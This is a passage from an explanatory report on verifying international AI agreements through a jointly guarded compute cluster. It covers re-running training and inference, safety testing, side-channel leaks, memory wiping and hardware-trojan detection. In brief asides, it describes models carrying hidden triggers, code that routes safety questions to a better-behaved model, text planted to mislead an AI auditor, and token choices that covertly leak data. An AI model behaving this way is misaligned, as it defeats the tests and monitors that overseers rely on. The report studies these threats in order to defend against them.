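These results are encouraging, but the models are tiny by current standards. Choi and colleagues did find that the memorization effect grew stronger in models of up to a billion parameters, though it seemed weaker toward the end of training. They also say their tests miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, small changes to the weights that could plant a backdoor, and perhaps a clever combination of known attacks. Arun and colleagues say this whole family of methods lacks rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks.

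That seems fair for a method used alone, but a treaty could add other constraints. For example, if compute accounting limits how much chip time A can hide, A has little left for fabricating a record. Baker and colleagues also suggest testing whether the model improved at the rate expected from its size and data, and whether the record matches values that network taps logged at the time. They caution that nobody knows which set of constraints would be enough.

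One of two especially serious gaps is in reinforcement learning, a standard part of training large models, in which the model produces much of the data it then learns from. A cannot derive a seed from data that do not exist yet, so the main defense of uniqueness fails. Baker and colleagues propose checking that A did not generate the data in a way that would help a forgery, but this is only a suggestion.

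The other gap concerns A's program. A could submit "training" code that reads the finished weights from a hidden place in the data and copies them over the old ones. The cluster would reproduce the declared result perfectly every time. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the code to have the form of ordinary training:

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g₁, …, gᵢ).

Each g is a gradient, the direction of change indicated by a batch of data, and u is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They suggest limiting u to fewer than 10,000 characters, which is too short to hide a model in. Their list of open research problems still includes checks of this sort, as well as a way to recognize code padded with useless calculations, which A could use to explain away chip time spent on something else.

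### Re-running answers to users

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is easier to check because each request stands on its own. A delivers the request, the answer, the settings and the model, and the cluster tests whether this model would have given this answer. The cluster can feed the model the request and the complete answer together and calculate in one pass what it would have chosen at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again token by token.

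A could have cheated by serving a different model from the one that passed the safety tests. It could also have served a compressed copy, which needs less computing, and used the computing time it saved for a secret project.

Models usually pick each token partly at random, which complicates the comparison. If A records the seed that the computer used to generate the randomness, the cluster can repeat the same choices, and A has almost no freedom to substitute other answers. Without the seed, B could check whether the answers are statistically typical of the declared model, but a great many answers would pass, and A could exploit that.

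### Why honest runs differ

Even with the same seed, two honest runs may not agree exactly. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of a sum can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips perform enormous numbers of such sums, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip is handling at that moment. Some models also send a request to different internal parts depending on what else is in the queue.

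Most of these differences are tiny, but a model sometimes has two nearly equal candidates for the next token. Rounding can then change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

One remedy is to make all runs agree to the last digit. This has become practical when the chip type and software are fixed. Baker and colleagues point out that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, and Cankaya and colleagues mention that DeepSeek has published deterministic software for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. But B may not want to fill its cluster with the same type of chip that A uses.

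Getting exactly the same results from different chips takes more computing time. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different NVIDIA chips perform their sums in the same order. Large matrix multiplications, the bulk of the work in AI, took less than 30% longer. Training and running a Llama model with one billion parameters took about 60% longer. This slowdown would be a heavy burden under a treaty, because A would have to use the slower software for all its declared work, not only for the small share that B re-runs.

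In return, re-runs that match exactly give A and B a way to settle disputes. In *Verde*, two parties who obtained different models from the same training run compare hashes of their checkpoints and find the last one that matches. They re-run the next stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they find the step, and then the operation, where their results first differ. A referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues designed this for customers of computing firms they don't trust, but it might also help when B's cluster reports "failed" and A blames the cluster. A third country could redo the one disputed multiplication on its own computer, though it would see a small piece of A's data.

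The alternative is to accept small differences and measure whether they look innocent. Karvonen and colleagues do this for inference. At each position the model gives every token i a score ℓ(i), and the seed supplies a random number g(i). The software picks the token with the highest value of ℓ(i) + T·g(i), where the "temperature" T sets how much chance matters. If A reported the token a and the cluster would have picked b, the discrepancy is

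[ ℓ(b) + T·g(b) ] − [ ℓ(a) + T·g(a) ].

The gap in score between the recorded token and the token chosen in the re-run is zero when the two agree and small when rounding decided a near tie. A different model produces larger gaps. The cluster averages the gap over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold obtained from honest runs on trusted machines.

In tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method could tell a heavily compressed model from the original almost without error after 300 tokens, and the only extra work for A is keeping the seed. It was less sensitive when the honest runs came from two types of NVIDIA chip. With a small Llama model, it still detected all four deviations tested within a few thousand tokens. With a larger Qwen model, it could not easily detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, because the honest runs already differed from each other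 by a similar amount.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which exposed the compressed model after only two tokens. But these fingerprints alone don't prove that the declared model wrote the text, because A could write any text it liked, run it through the declared model afterward, and obtain perfect fingerprints.

Any tolerance lets A hide some information by choosing between tokens that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues, using earlier research by Rinberg and colleagues, estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token. That is very little for one answer, but if A controlled every output of a 200,000-chip center running at full capacity, it could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest leak remaining in their design. The tolerance does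 little harm to checks on whether A served the declared model, so exact agreement is worth more to B if B also relies on the taps to contain secret work.

### Testing the declared model for safety

Once the cluster has confirmed which model A trained and served, B can run the agreed safety tests on that model there. The weights are already in the cluster for the re-runs, and their hash confirms that the tested model is the one that came out of the declared training and produced the sampled answers. B loads its own questions, which A does not see in advance, so A cannot train the model to answer them well.

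Baker and colleagues describe such tests as a backup for tests on A's own chips. The two sets of tests could use different questions, so that neither a flaw in one set nor a broken security feature in A's hardware would decide the outcome alone.

A could still try to cheat on the test. Its program might detect safety questions and pass them to a better-behaved model, so B has to examine the code as well as the weights. A could also have trained the model to behave well until it receives a secret signal. Test questions alone are unlikely to reveal this, but an AI model inside the cluster could also search the data in the verified training record for suspicious patterns, or for material that the agreement forbids, such as disguised biological sequences.

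Some rules can be checked without test questions. For example, if the agreement limits how much computing may go into a model, the cluster can count the operations in the record and compare the total with the limit.

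## How two rivals can guard one facility

Re-execution and safety tests both require A to bring its weights, data and code to machines that B owns. Baker and colleagues divide guard duty at the cluster according to what each side could lose.

B guards and operates the machines, while A, or someone A trusts, controls the "outer room" around them. A decides which cables pass through the walls and blocks radio signals, possibly with a large Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that stops most radio waves). A's guards make sure nobody leaves with an unapproved storage device, and its representatives watch B's operators to confirm that the screens show only what they should.

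B could bribe A's guards, but Baker and colleagues point out that A already runs this risk in its own data centers. To check each other, the two states would need a second cluster with the roles reversed, where A's machines are in a room that B controls.

### From entry to exit

Before A brings in anything secret, B installs the machines and seals them so that tampering would leave a trace, and A searches for equipment that doesn't belong in a server, such as a hidden antenna. Nuclear arms control offers a model for handling visitors, since representatives of the inspected side have for decades accompanied inspectors at all times during their visits.

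A then delivers the files. Harack and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted data into a facility with no outside connections and delivering the decryption keys separately, with each key locked so that only the intended machine can use it. The machines check the files against the commitments B already holds, such as the time-stamped hashes from the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

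A could use the program it runs on B's machines to attack them, for instance by exploiting a flaw in B's software to change a result from "failed" to "passed". B can confine the program with a hypervisor, which is software that isolates programs on the same machine from each other. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in the Linux operating system, so B can examine them much more thoroughly. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing.

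The verdict has to pass through the room that A controls. A short line of plain text is the safest format, because A can read it before it goes out. Officials from both sides can write the verdict down so that A cannot change it later. They should release it at a time fixed in advance, so that the timing cannot carry a hidden message. Afterward, the two sides erase the machines or destroy any part that may still hold A's data. A's guards let no equipment out until this is done.

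### What a short answer can reveal

Scher and Thiergart note that such a facility could examine a model's architecture or test scores and still report only a brief answer. The answer's length matters because A's guards can count the bits that leave, even though they cannot tell what a backdoored chip has hidden in a message.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, holds 8 trillion bits. If each check may release 1,000 bits, B would need 8 billion checks to copy the model out, or about 15,000 years at one check per minute. A cruder copy at 2 bits per parameter would still take 2 billion checks.

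The same limit does little to protect small secrets. A description of a new training method might fit into 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits), which B could extract in 80 checks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that outputs measured in kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data. A thorough Verifier may want to sample thousands of segments, so A should insist on one verdict for the whole batch and a cap on the total bits released over the life of the agreement. At 10,000 bits a year, the training method would take eight years to leak, by which time it might be worth little.

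A decryption key is even smaller, typically 256 bits, and would fit into a single 1,000-bit answer. If B had copied A's encrypted files on their way to the cluster, that one answer would let B decrypt the whole model. A should therefore carry the drives itself and never let B handle them outside the room.

A is much better off if the answer is only "passed" or "failed". The training method would then take 80,000 checks, and an honest A would expect to pass nearly all of them. B's machine could send information only by reporting false failures, which A would notice. More generally, Baker and colleagues observe that a Prover who knows which tests will run can predict some of the output and look for anything that does not fit. This protection is weaker when B keeps its test questions secret.

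### Who decides what to ask

A pass-or-fail verdict suits a fixed program that both sides have read in advance. Writing that program requires a lot of foresight, because it has to handle whatever models and file formats A brings, though the agreement could require A to use a standard format. The program also cannot follow up on anything unexpected.

Human auditors need to see intermediate results to decide what to try next. Naming one suspicious segment out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. A 200-word explanation of the problem takes about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits, and nine explanations of that length could convey the entire training method. The auditors also remember what they see, and guards can't search their memories when they leave. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing them a fixed amount of information beyond the verdict or, at the extreme, physically isolating auditors who volunteer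 for it.

An AI auditor could investigate just as freely without leaving the cluster, and the two sides could erase its memory afterward. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have become much more capable since then, so reliability and security are now the bigger concerns. A could plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. The two sides would have to agree on who supplies the auditor. A would expect an auditor from B to put A's secrets in its report, and B would expect one from A to overlook violations. B's auditor seems the better choice because A can limit the length of the report, while B has no comparable defense against an auditor that doesn't report violations.

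Secret test questions create a similar problem, since A cannot read them to check what they are meant to find out. The program that runs them could allow questions to the model but block access to individual weights. Harack and colleagues also call for "meta-evaluations", methods for showing that a secret test serves its declared purpose.

### Signals through walls and wires

An output limit is useless if the machines can send information by another route. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects measurements of these routes. Some need no special transmitter. A program can send a message by controlling the radio waves that ordinary memory chips give off, or down the power line by varying the processor's workload. The table applies the measured speeds to the two secrets from the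 calculation above.

| Route in the experiment | Bits per second | Time for the 10-kilobyte method | Time for the trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 0.8 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Changes in a processor's power use, through the power line | 1,000 | 80 seconds | 250 years |
| Magnetic field from a processor, through a Faraday cage, at 1.5 m | 40 | 33 minutes | 6,300 years |

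Equipment built for the purpose can be much faster. In one experiment, ultrasound carried 17 million bits per second through about 6 cm of steel.

The defenses rest on a law of communication theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = W · log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, W is the range of frequencies available, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. A can reduce S with metal walls and filters on the power cables, and increase N with a jammer. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, A has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. This seems achievable for radio waves, since tests indicate some existing enclosures weaken them by a factor of ten billion over much of the relevant range. Sound and cooling water need other measures, such as gaps between the racks and a tank in which the water falls through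 air, so that no continuous column of water carries a signal out.

MIRI expects that a combination of such defenses could limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone trusts the design. MIRI also considers the opposite situation, in which the Prover owns the building and the Verifier wants to stop it from running secret AI work there. A few thousand bits per second would be of little use for such work, and a cheating Prover loses the first time inspectors catch it.

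In a trusted cluster, B might steal the secret, and catching B would not undo the theft. At 5,000 bits per second, B could extract the training method in 16 seconds. A would have to limit leaks to a much lower rate, and even at 10 bits per second the method would take little more than two hours to extract. But because A has only one small room to protect, it can afford thicker shielding, a separate power supply and a wide empty space around the walls. The empty space would help most against magnetic signals, which fade quickly with distance.

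### Clearing the machines

Data can stay in a chip after a job ends. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) described a flaw in graphics chips from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination that let one program recover data another had left in memory, including a user's conversation with a language model. B's machines might also have hidden storage that keeps data when the power is off. So A needs more than an on-screen message as proof that the machines have erased its data.

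Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The idea is to make a machine fill all its memory with numbers that it cannot quickly calculate again. Amodo Design developed it for a Verifier checking a Prover's machines, but it should also work in the other direction. A would send B's machine a starting value, from which the machine computes a label L for every memory location n:

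L(n) = H( n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ) ).

Here p₁ to pₖ are earlier locations, so each label depends on others before it. A then asks for the labels at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. In the tests, the processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in that time, while recreating a missing label would have taken at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly and on time must have stored the labels, which leaves no room for A's data.

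On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and an attached drive. After tests on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips, Amodo Design estimated that overwriting one unit of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. The extra time is a good reason to follow Shavit in leaving permanent storage out of the cluster.

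Amodo Design expects that less than one gibibyte per system (about 1.07 billion bytes) would escape the wipe, for example because the erasing program needs some space. A trillion-parameter model would not fit in a gibibyte, but more than 100,000 copies of a 10-kilobyte training method would. A therefore cannot rely on wiping alone to protect small secrets. It can keep the machines in the outer room permanently and let them out only as scrap. This would also settle what happens to broken parts, which B would like to examine for sabotage but A would not want to leave the room. The two sides could examine them there and then shred them.

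### A shared building and a choice of host

In the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues describe, both states would guard the whole facility together, rather than dividing it into B's machines and A's room. Inspectors would check the equipment during installation and return for repairs, upgrades and surprise visits. Between visits, cameras, acoustic sensors and accelerometers would monitor for tampering. Confidential computing would keep each side's data hidden from the other. The facility could have no outside connections at all, or a gateway could encrypt all outgoing data using one key from each side, so that neither could read it alone. Harack and colleagues warn that cutting off every possible signal is harder than it looks, and that it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify a facility isolated in this way.

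A could post guards at the exits of a shared facility too, so its secrets might be about as safe there as in a cluster that B supplies. The machines are the greater risk. Harack and colleagues concede that random inspection cannot protect a system that a single altered part could compromise. In a shared facility, one such part might read both states' secrets or falsify results for either of them. Wiping the memory also matters more, because both states' data pass through it. Harack and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, and they note that American and Soviet teams built nuclear verification technology together. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

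The building's location matters most if the agreement breaks down. On B's territory, soldiers could storm the outer room while A's weights were in the machines, whereas B would lose only hardware and test questions if A seized the machines on its own territory. Scher and Thiergart expect that the information involved might one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons, and a government is unlikely to send such information abroad. A's territory therefore seems the better choice for a cluster that B supplies, provided that B can guard its machines there and shield them from attacks through the building's power and cooling.

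A shared facility has no such natural location, so Harack and colleagues place it on neutral ground. With a neutral host, neither rival can simply take over the building. But both could pressure the host or spy on its staff, and A's data would have to cross a border.

An international body, rather than the host country, could run the machines on A's territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in a similar way, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. Baker and colleagues think a Prover would more readily trust such a body not to steal its secrets or sabotage equipment, but that the body might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. B would also have to trust results from machines it no longer guards.

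### When A and B disagree about a result

If the cluster fails to reproduce a stretch of A's training, the easiest response is to rerun it on other machines in the cluster. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found at most one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At those rates, a cluster of 1,000 devices running for 100 hours would have at most a 0.3% chance of any such error, so a mismatch that recurs is almost certainly not a random fault.

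If the cluster reports a mismatch, B needs to know more, and each further answer reveals more of what A wants to keep secret. A can explain the mismatch, perhaps to a standing commission of experts like those in earlier arms control treaties, and B can take more samples. If doubt remains, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly intrusive steps. The two sides can let the cluster release longer answers, or let more people see the declaration, starting with A's own employees, who already know much of what it contains. As a last resort, B's experts read A's code directly, which gives up the confidentiality of the code they read. If B suspects a serious ongoing violation, it can demand that A switch off some of its data centers during the investigation, at great expense to A.

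Both sides could abuse this process. B's machines could report faults that never happened to justify longer answers, so repeat runs and investigations should count toward the same cap on released bits as ordinary checks. If A can run the disputed job on its own machines and gets a different result, it also has a reason to refuse further disclosure until B explains the difference. A could commit many small violations and rely on each one remaining ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this.

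Harack and colleagues describe a way to put more pressure on A. A's data center would encrypt each newly trained model with one key from A and one from B, and B would release its key only after a successful check. An unexplained result would delay the release, so A would want to explain it quickly. But B could also withhold its key even if A were honest, leaving A with a model that it had paid for but could not use, and might have to train again. A state that expects its rival to cheat may well refuse to give it that power.

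## How to obtain chips that both sides can accept

Every source of chips for the cluster has drawbacks for one side. B's machines would reproduce A's results most faithfully if they used the same type of chip as A, because A's software would run unchanged and rounding differences would stay small. But that chip may come from a company in A's country, and B may suspect that it contains a backdoor that makes false declarations pass. If B brings chips from its own suppliers, it has more reason to trust the results, but A has to rewrite its software for chips that round differently and may be slower. A may also worry about what the unfamiliar hardware can store or transmit.

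In the example where the United States and China both use NVIDIA chips, the American Verifier can fill its cluster with NVIDIA chips too. The Chinese Verifier has to choose between NVIDIA chips, which it suspects, and other chips, which behave differently from the ones it is checking. American export controls may also keep it from buying NVIDIA's best products.

### How clean the chips have to be

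Scher and Thiergart's mutually trusted data center requires the parties to be confident that nobody in the chip supply chain, such as NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, the memory maker Micron, or Intel, has planted a weakness. They think most security work can ignore hardware backdoors, but not when the opponents are this capable. They do not know what would create such confidence and think building it might require "years of collaboration".

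Baker and colleagues think B may be able to use AI chips it distrusts. B could surround them with supporting parts, such as ordinary processors and network chips, from suppliers it trusts. It could also protect them against known attacks and compare their results with other hardware's. If someone found a flaw, B might have a small number of corrected chips made, which would cost far less than replacing all of A's chips.

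The disagreement is limited, because Scher and Thiergart also say that several layers of standard security might be enough even with insecure AI chips. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from considering different kinds of facility. Chips in a shared data center have to compute correctly and keep data secret, and no test can show that a chip will never leak. Chips in a cluster that B supplies only have to compute correctly, which B can check by repeating the computation another way.

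The supporting parts matter because they can limit the information available to a backdoor. Suppose A wants a backdoor in the AI chips to make a false stretch of training pass. The chips would have to output the weights A declared instead of the ones they computed. If a trusted processor withholds the declared weights from the AI chips until the re-run is over and then makes the comparison itself, the chips won't have the weights they need to output. A would have to smuggle them in with the code or data, where B's other checks might find them. The fast check on users' answers lacks this protection because the cluster feeds the recorded answer into the model, so a dishonest chip could return scores that favor that answer.

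### Chips from B's own suppliers

B's most direct defense against a deliberate backdoor is to buy from companies it trusts. Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible way. A's spies could still get into a trusted factory, but A can no longer ask a friendly company for help.

Using more chips can mostly make up for slower ones. If B's samples would keep 100 of A's chips busy and B's chips are a quarter as fast, B needs 400 of its own. That may be acceptable in a cluster much smaller than the data centers it checks.

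Software is a bigger obstacle, because A's engineers have tuned their programs to A's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that A convert the code itself, which also keeps B's programmers from reading it. If A is honest, it has good reason to convert the code carefully, since a poor conversion would make its own work fail the check. But A could also hide a trick in the converted program, so B has to apply the same restrictions to it as to the original.

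Conversion also lets B test chips of A's type by running the same job on both kinds of hardware and comparing the results. If the program is fully deterministic across the two, the results must be identical, so any change made by a backdoor would be visible. Otherwise, a backdoor can escape detection only if its changes stay within the range of ordinary rounding differences, which could be wide. Even two types of NVIDIA chip differed enough to cause Karvonen and colleagues some trouble, and chips from two unrelated makers will probably be harder to reconcile.

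B needs A's type of chip to answer some questions, whatever B's own suppliers can offer. For compute accounting, B needs to know how long a job should take on A's hardware and how much power it should use. Baker and colleagues suggest that B copy just one pod, a group of closely connected chips, rather than a larger part of A's data center. B could also build a simplified model of the chip from physical measurements and look for jobs that take more time or power than the model predicts, which might reveal a chip that secretly does extra work.

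A third possibility is to emulate A's chip in software on processors that B trusts. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the real chip uses, and warned that it would be practical only at very small scales. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 comparable chips would need ten hours to emulate one hour of a single chip's work, and more than a year to emulate one hour of a training job on 1,000 chips.

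Emulation could still help settle disputes. A and B can first narrow a disagreement down to one operation, as in the procedure that Arun and colleagues designed. If that operation takes a millisecond on the real chip, emulating it takes about ten seconds. The emulator reproduces only the functions that B knows about, so if B wrote it correctly and the real chip gives a different answer, the chip does not match its description.

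### What a second maker's chips add

If B compares two makers' chips to expose a backdoor in one of them, it should run most or all of its sample on both. A sample of 300 segments from a record in which 1% are false contains about three false ones. If B runs the whole sample on the suspect chips but repeats only a random tenth of it on another maker's, there is a 73% chance that it repeats none of the three.

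B can still use the suspect chips to make its check more precise, by accepting a segment only if both types of hardware reproduce it. If the chips of A's type work as claimed, they catch small deviations that the other maker's chips cannot distinguish from rounding. Even if they are rigged to pass every segment, B has the looser check it would get from the other maker's chips alone.

This supports Baker and colleagues' view that not every chip in the cluster has to be clean, but only if B has access to some independent chips that can run the jobs. A state without them would have to rely on hardware it suspects, which is close to the situation that worries Scher and Thiergart. The comparison also fails if both makers' chips contain coordinated backdoors. Two brands may share a factory or a memory supplier, so B should check the chips' supply chains as well as their brands.

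### A design that both sides have vetted

A and B could instead agree on a published design that both have examined. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states might do this for the small guarantee processor that would monitor an AI chip.

Adapting an existing product is quickest, but commercial designers usually plan for weaker attackers and rush to release new chips. Open projects such as OpenTitan avoid many of these problems, but one side may still fear a subtle weakness that reviewers cannot see. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A and B could make such a weakness harder to hide by designing a new chip together and justifying every choice to each other, so that any choice the chip's purpose doesn't explain would stand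 out.

If the two sides cannot work together that closely, each could build its own processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each processor would block a backdoor in the other, and a third country could trust the pair as long as it believed the two blocs were not colluding. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

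Joint design is much more realistic for a small processor than for an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that open processors are far slower than leading AI hardware. The designer of a leading AI chip would also have to disclose valuable trade secrets, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly taken much of this information already. A and B could gain more by jointly designing the supporting parts, such as the processor that hashes A's files, compares the results and writes the verdict.

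A chip can still be unsound when its design is sound, because design software has to turn the readable description into a layout, which maps every circuit element, and a factory then has to produce that layout. B could check the layout by running the design software again, but this takes a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one modern design. The software also may not give the same layout twice.

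The layout also has to leave a saboteur little room to add hidden functions. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for the 7-nanometer generation. Three attackers kept inserting hidden functions, and even the highly optimized layouts retained some exploitable weaknesses. The contest involved only layouts, not manufactured chips.

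Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem for treaty uses of confidential computing is that hardware is hard to audit, and notes that manufacturing remains opaque even where designs are open. She adds that if an auditor is given access to the factory, others must then trust the auditor. That is less of a problem in a treaty, because B can send its own auditors.

### Taking some chips apart

B could pick chips at random, take some apart layer by layer, and put the rest in the cluster. This could also work if A has to supply the chips, since A would not know which ones B would destroy. Like any inspection of samples, this cannot reveal a backdoor in the layout itself.

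*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public evidence on how well this works. One team created ten differences between each of four real chips and its design file. Some were extra logic cells (small standard blocks that perform operations such as "and" or "or"), and others were cells swapped for different ones. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design file.

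| Chip generation | Logic cells | Planted changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometers | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nanometers | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nanometers | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nanometers | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. It missed three swapped cells, all on the chip with the smallest features. The false alarms on that chip amount to only about 0.025% of its cells, but an analyst still has to check 360 places to find seven real changes.

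In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method. It averages many examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then compares the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The method missed none of the planted changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

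But the original team had chosen its changes at random, and a saboteur would choose more carefully, so Dorschel and colleagues searched for cells that do different things but look the same. The 28-nanometer chip's set of cells had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometer sets had one each, and the 65-nanometer set had none that matched perfectly. In a typical pair, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

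To show what swapping lookalike cells can do, the researchers altered the design of a small open processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processor, because existing pictures showed what nearly all of its cells would look like. Better imaging might distinguish some of the lookalike pairs. Designers would also lose little by leaving lookalike cells out, which would be a sensible rule for any chip that A and B vet together.

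Current AI chips are much harder to inspect. NVIDIA's H100, a nominally 4-nanometer chip from 2022, covers 814 square millimeters, while the 28-nanometer test covered less than one. At the test's speed and rate of false alarms per area, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the H100's cells, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Both estimates are optimistic, because smaller features need finer pictures and the test did not cover the layers of wiring above the cells.

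Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by removing a different number of layers from each of several copies of the chip, using many electron beams at once, or scanning only the parts that matter for security. With enough money, B could probably solve the speed problem. But the experiments used older chips, so they don't show whether the detection rate would hold up at today's feature sizes.

The experiments also assume a fairly limited saboteur. Puschner and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues both assume that the original design has not been sabotaged. Dorschel and colleagues also consider only swaps between standard cells, and they write that no practical defense exists against an unrestricted attacker. A factory fully under A's control could change the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the visible shapes.

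Sampling also works poorly when only a few chips are altered. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could do this by using a separate mask, the template that prints the circuit, for a small part of a batch.

Sources disagree about how many people would have to know about such sabotage. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's mask normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, which means many employees would hear of it. Dorschel and colleagues think one person with access to the design files could swap cells unnoticed. Both could be right, because someone who alters the files before the factory accepts them doesn't have to request a change. B's inspectors should therefore check the files at the handover, in addition to watching the production line.

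Dissection is most useful in combination with repeated computation, because they miss different things.

| Where the backdoor is | Repeating the job on another chip of the same type | Taking sample chips apart | Repeating the job on another maker's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a few chips of the batch | Usually exposes it | Probably misses it | Exposes it |
| In every chip, added at the factory | Misses it | May expose it | Exposes it |
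| In the design | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| In both makers' chips, coordinated | Misses it | May expose it if a factory added it | Misses it |

Repeating a computation on different chips reveals a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the result by more than results normally vary between chips without one. Repetition also cannot detect a chip that computes correctly while storing A's secrets.

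### What nuclear inspectors tried

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. The owner of a warhead, called the host, has to convince an inspector that the warhead is real without revealing its design, but measurements that could settle this would expose classified details. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the common solution, an information barrier, which hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". The inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the result, and the host has to trust that the device reveals nothing else.

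The United States and Russia worked on such equipment with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that measured a classified plutonium component behind a barrier. In 2009, Russian scientists in Sarov demonstrated their own system to American colleagues. In 2007, Britain and Norway began a joint project that produced a simpler barrier.

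These projects showed that a device can measure a sensitive object and display only a short answer. They did not settle how one side could trust electronics that the other had built or held. Publishing the software does not solve this by itself. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking code that would secretly falsify a comparison of warhead measurements. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), which cites that contest, shows that researchers were still looking for ways to detect tampering in arms control equipment.

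Some advocates of AI treaties say that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. The public record seems to support this, and no treaty between them has put an information barrier for warheads into use. But this is weak evidence that agreement is impossible, because the two governments never had to accept a common chip to get the treaties they wanted. Those treaties mainly limited missiles and launchers, which inspectors could count, and simple neutron detectors were enough to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

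Random selection also works less well for chips than for warheads. For some warhead checks, the inspector needs a genuine warhead to compare others with, and could get one by choosing at random from missiles on active duty. A host that put fakes on those missiles would weaken its own defenses. B could similarly pick chips from A's working data centers, but a dormant backdoor would not interfere with A's own work, so B could not conclude that the chips are clean just because A uses them.

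Some researchers have responded to the problem by avoiding modern chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a barrier made from analog circuits that distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. The paper notes that nobody can yet inspect modern digital chips completely, and compares the analog barrier with digital ones built from modern or vintage electronics. The analog barrier is less flexible because changing the measurement means physically changing the circuit.

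A trusted cluster can follow this example only in part, because re-running a stretch of AI training takes far more computing than simple electronics can provide. A and B could still use simple, inspectable electronics for small tasks, such as passing a one-word verdict out of the room. For the AI chips, B would have to rely mainly on comparing results, unless it adopted a design that doesn't need jointly accepted chips.

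## What a trusted cluster costs in money, time and logistics

Nobody seems to have published a full budget for a trusted cluster. Published figures either cover single parts, such as taps and storage, or are targets for the total. An estimate therefore has to combine a few sourced numbers with many assumptions.

### How many chips B needs

The number of chips in the cluster is

n = N · s · k,

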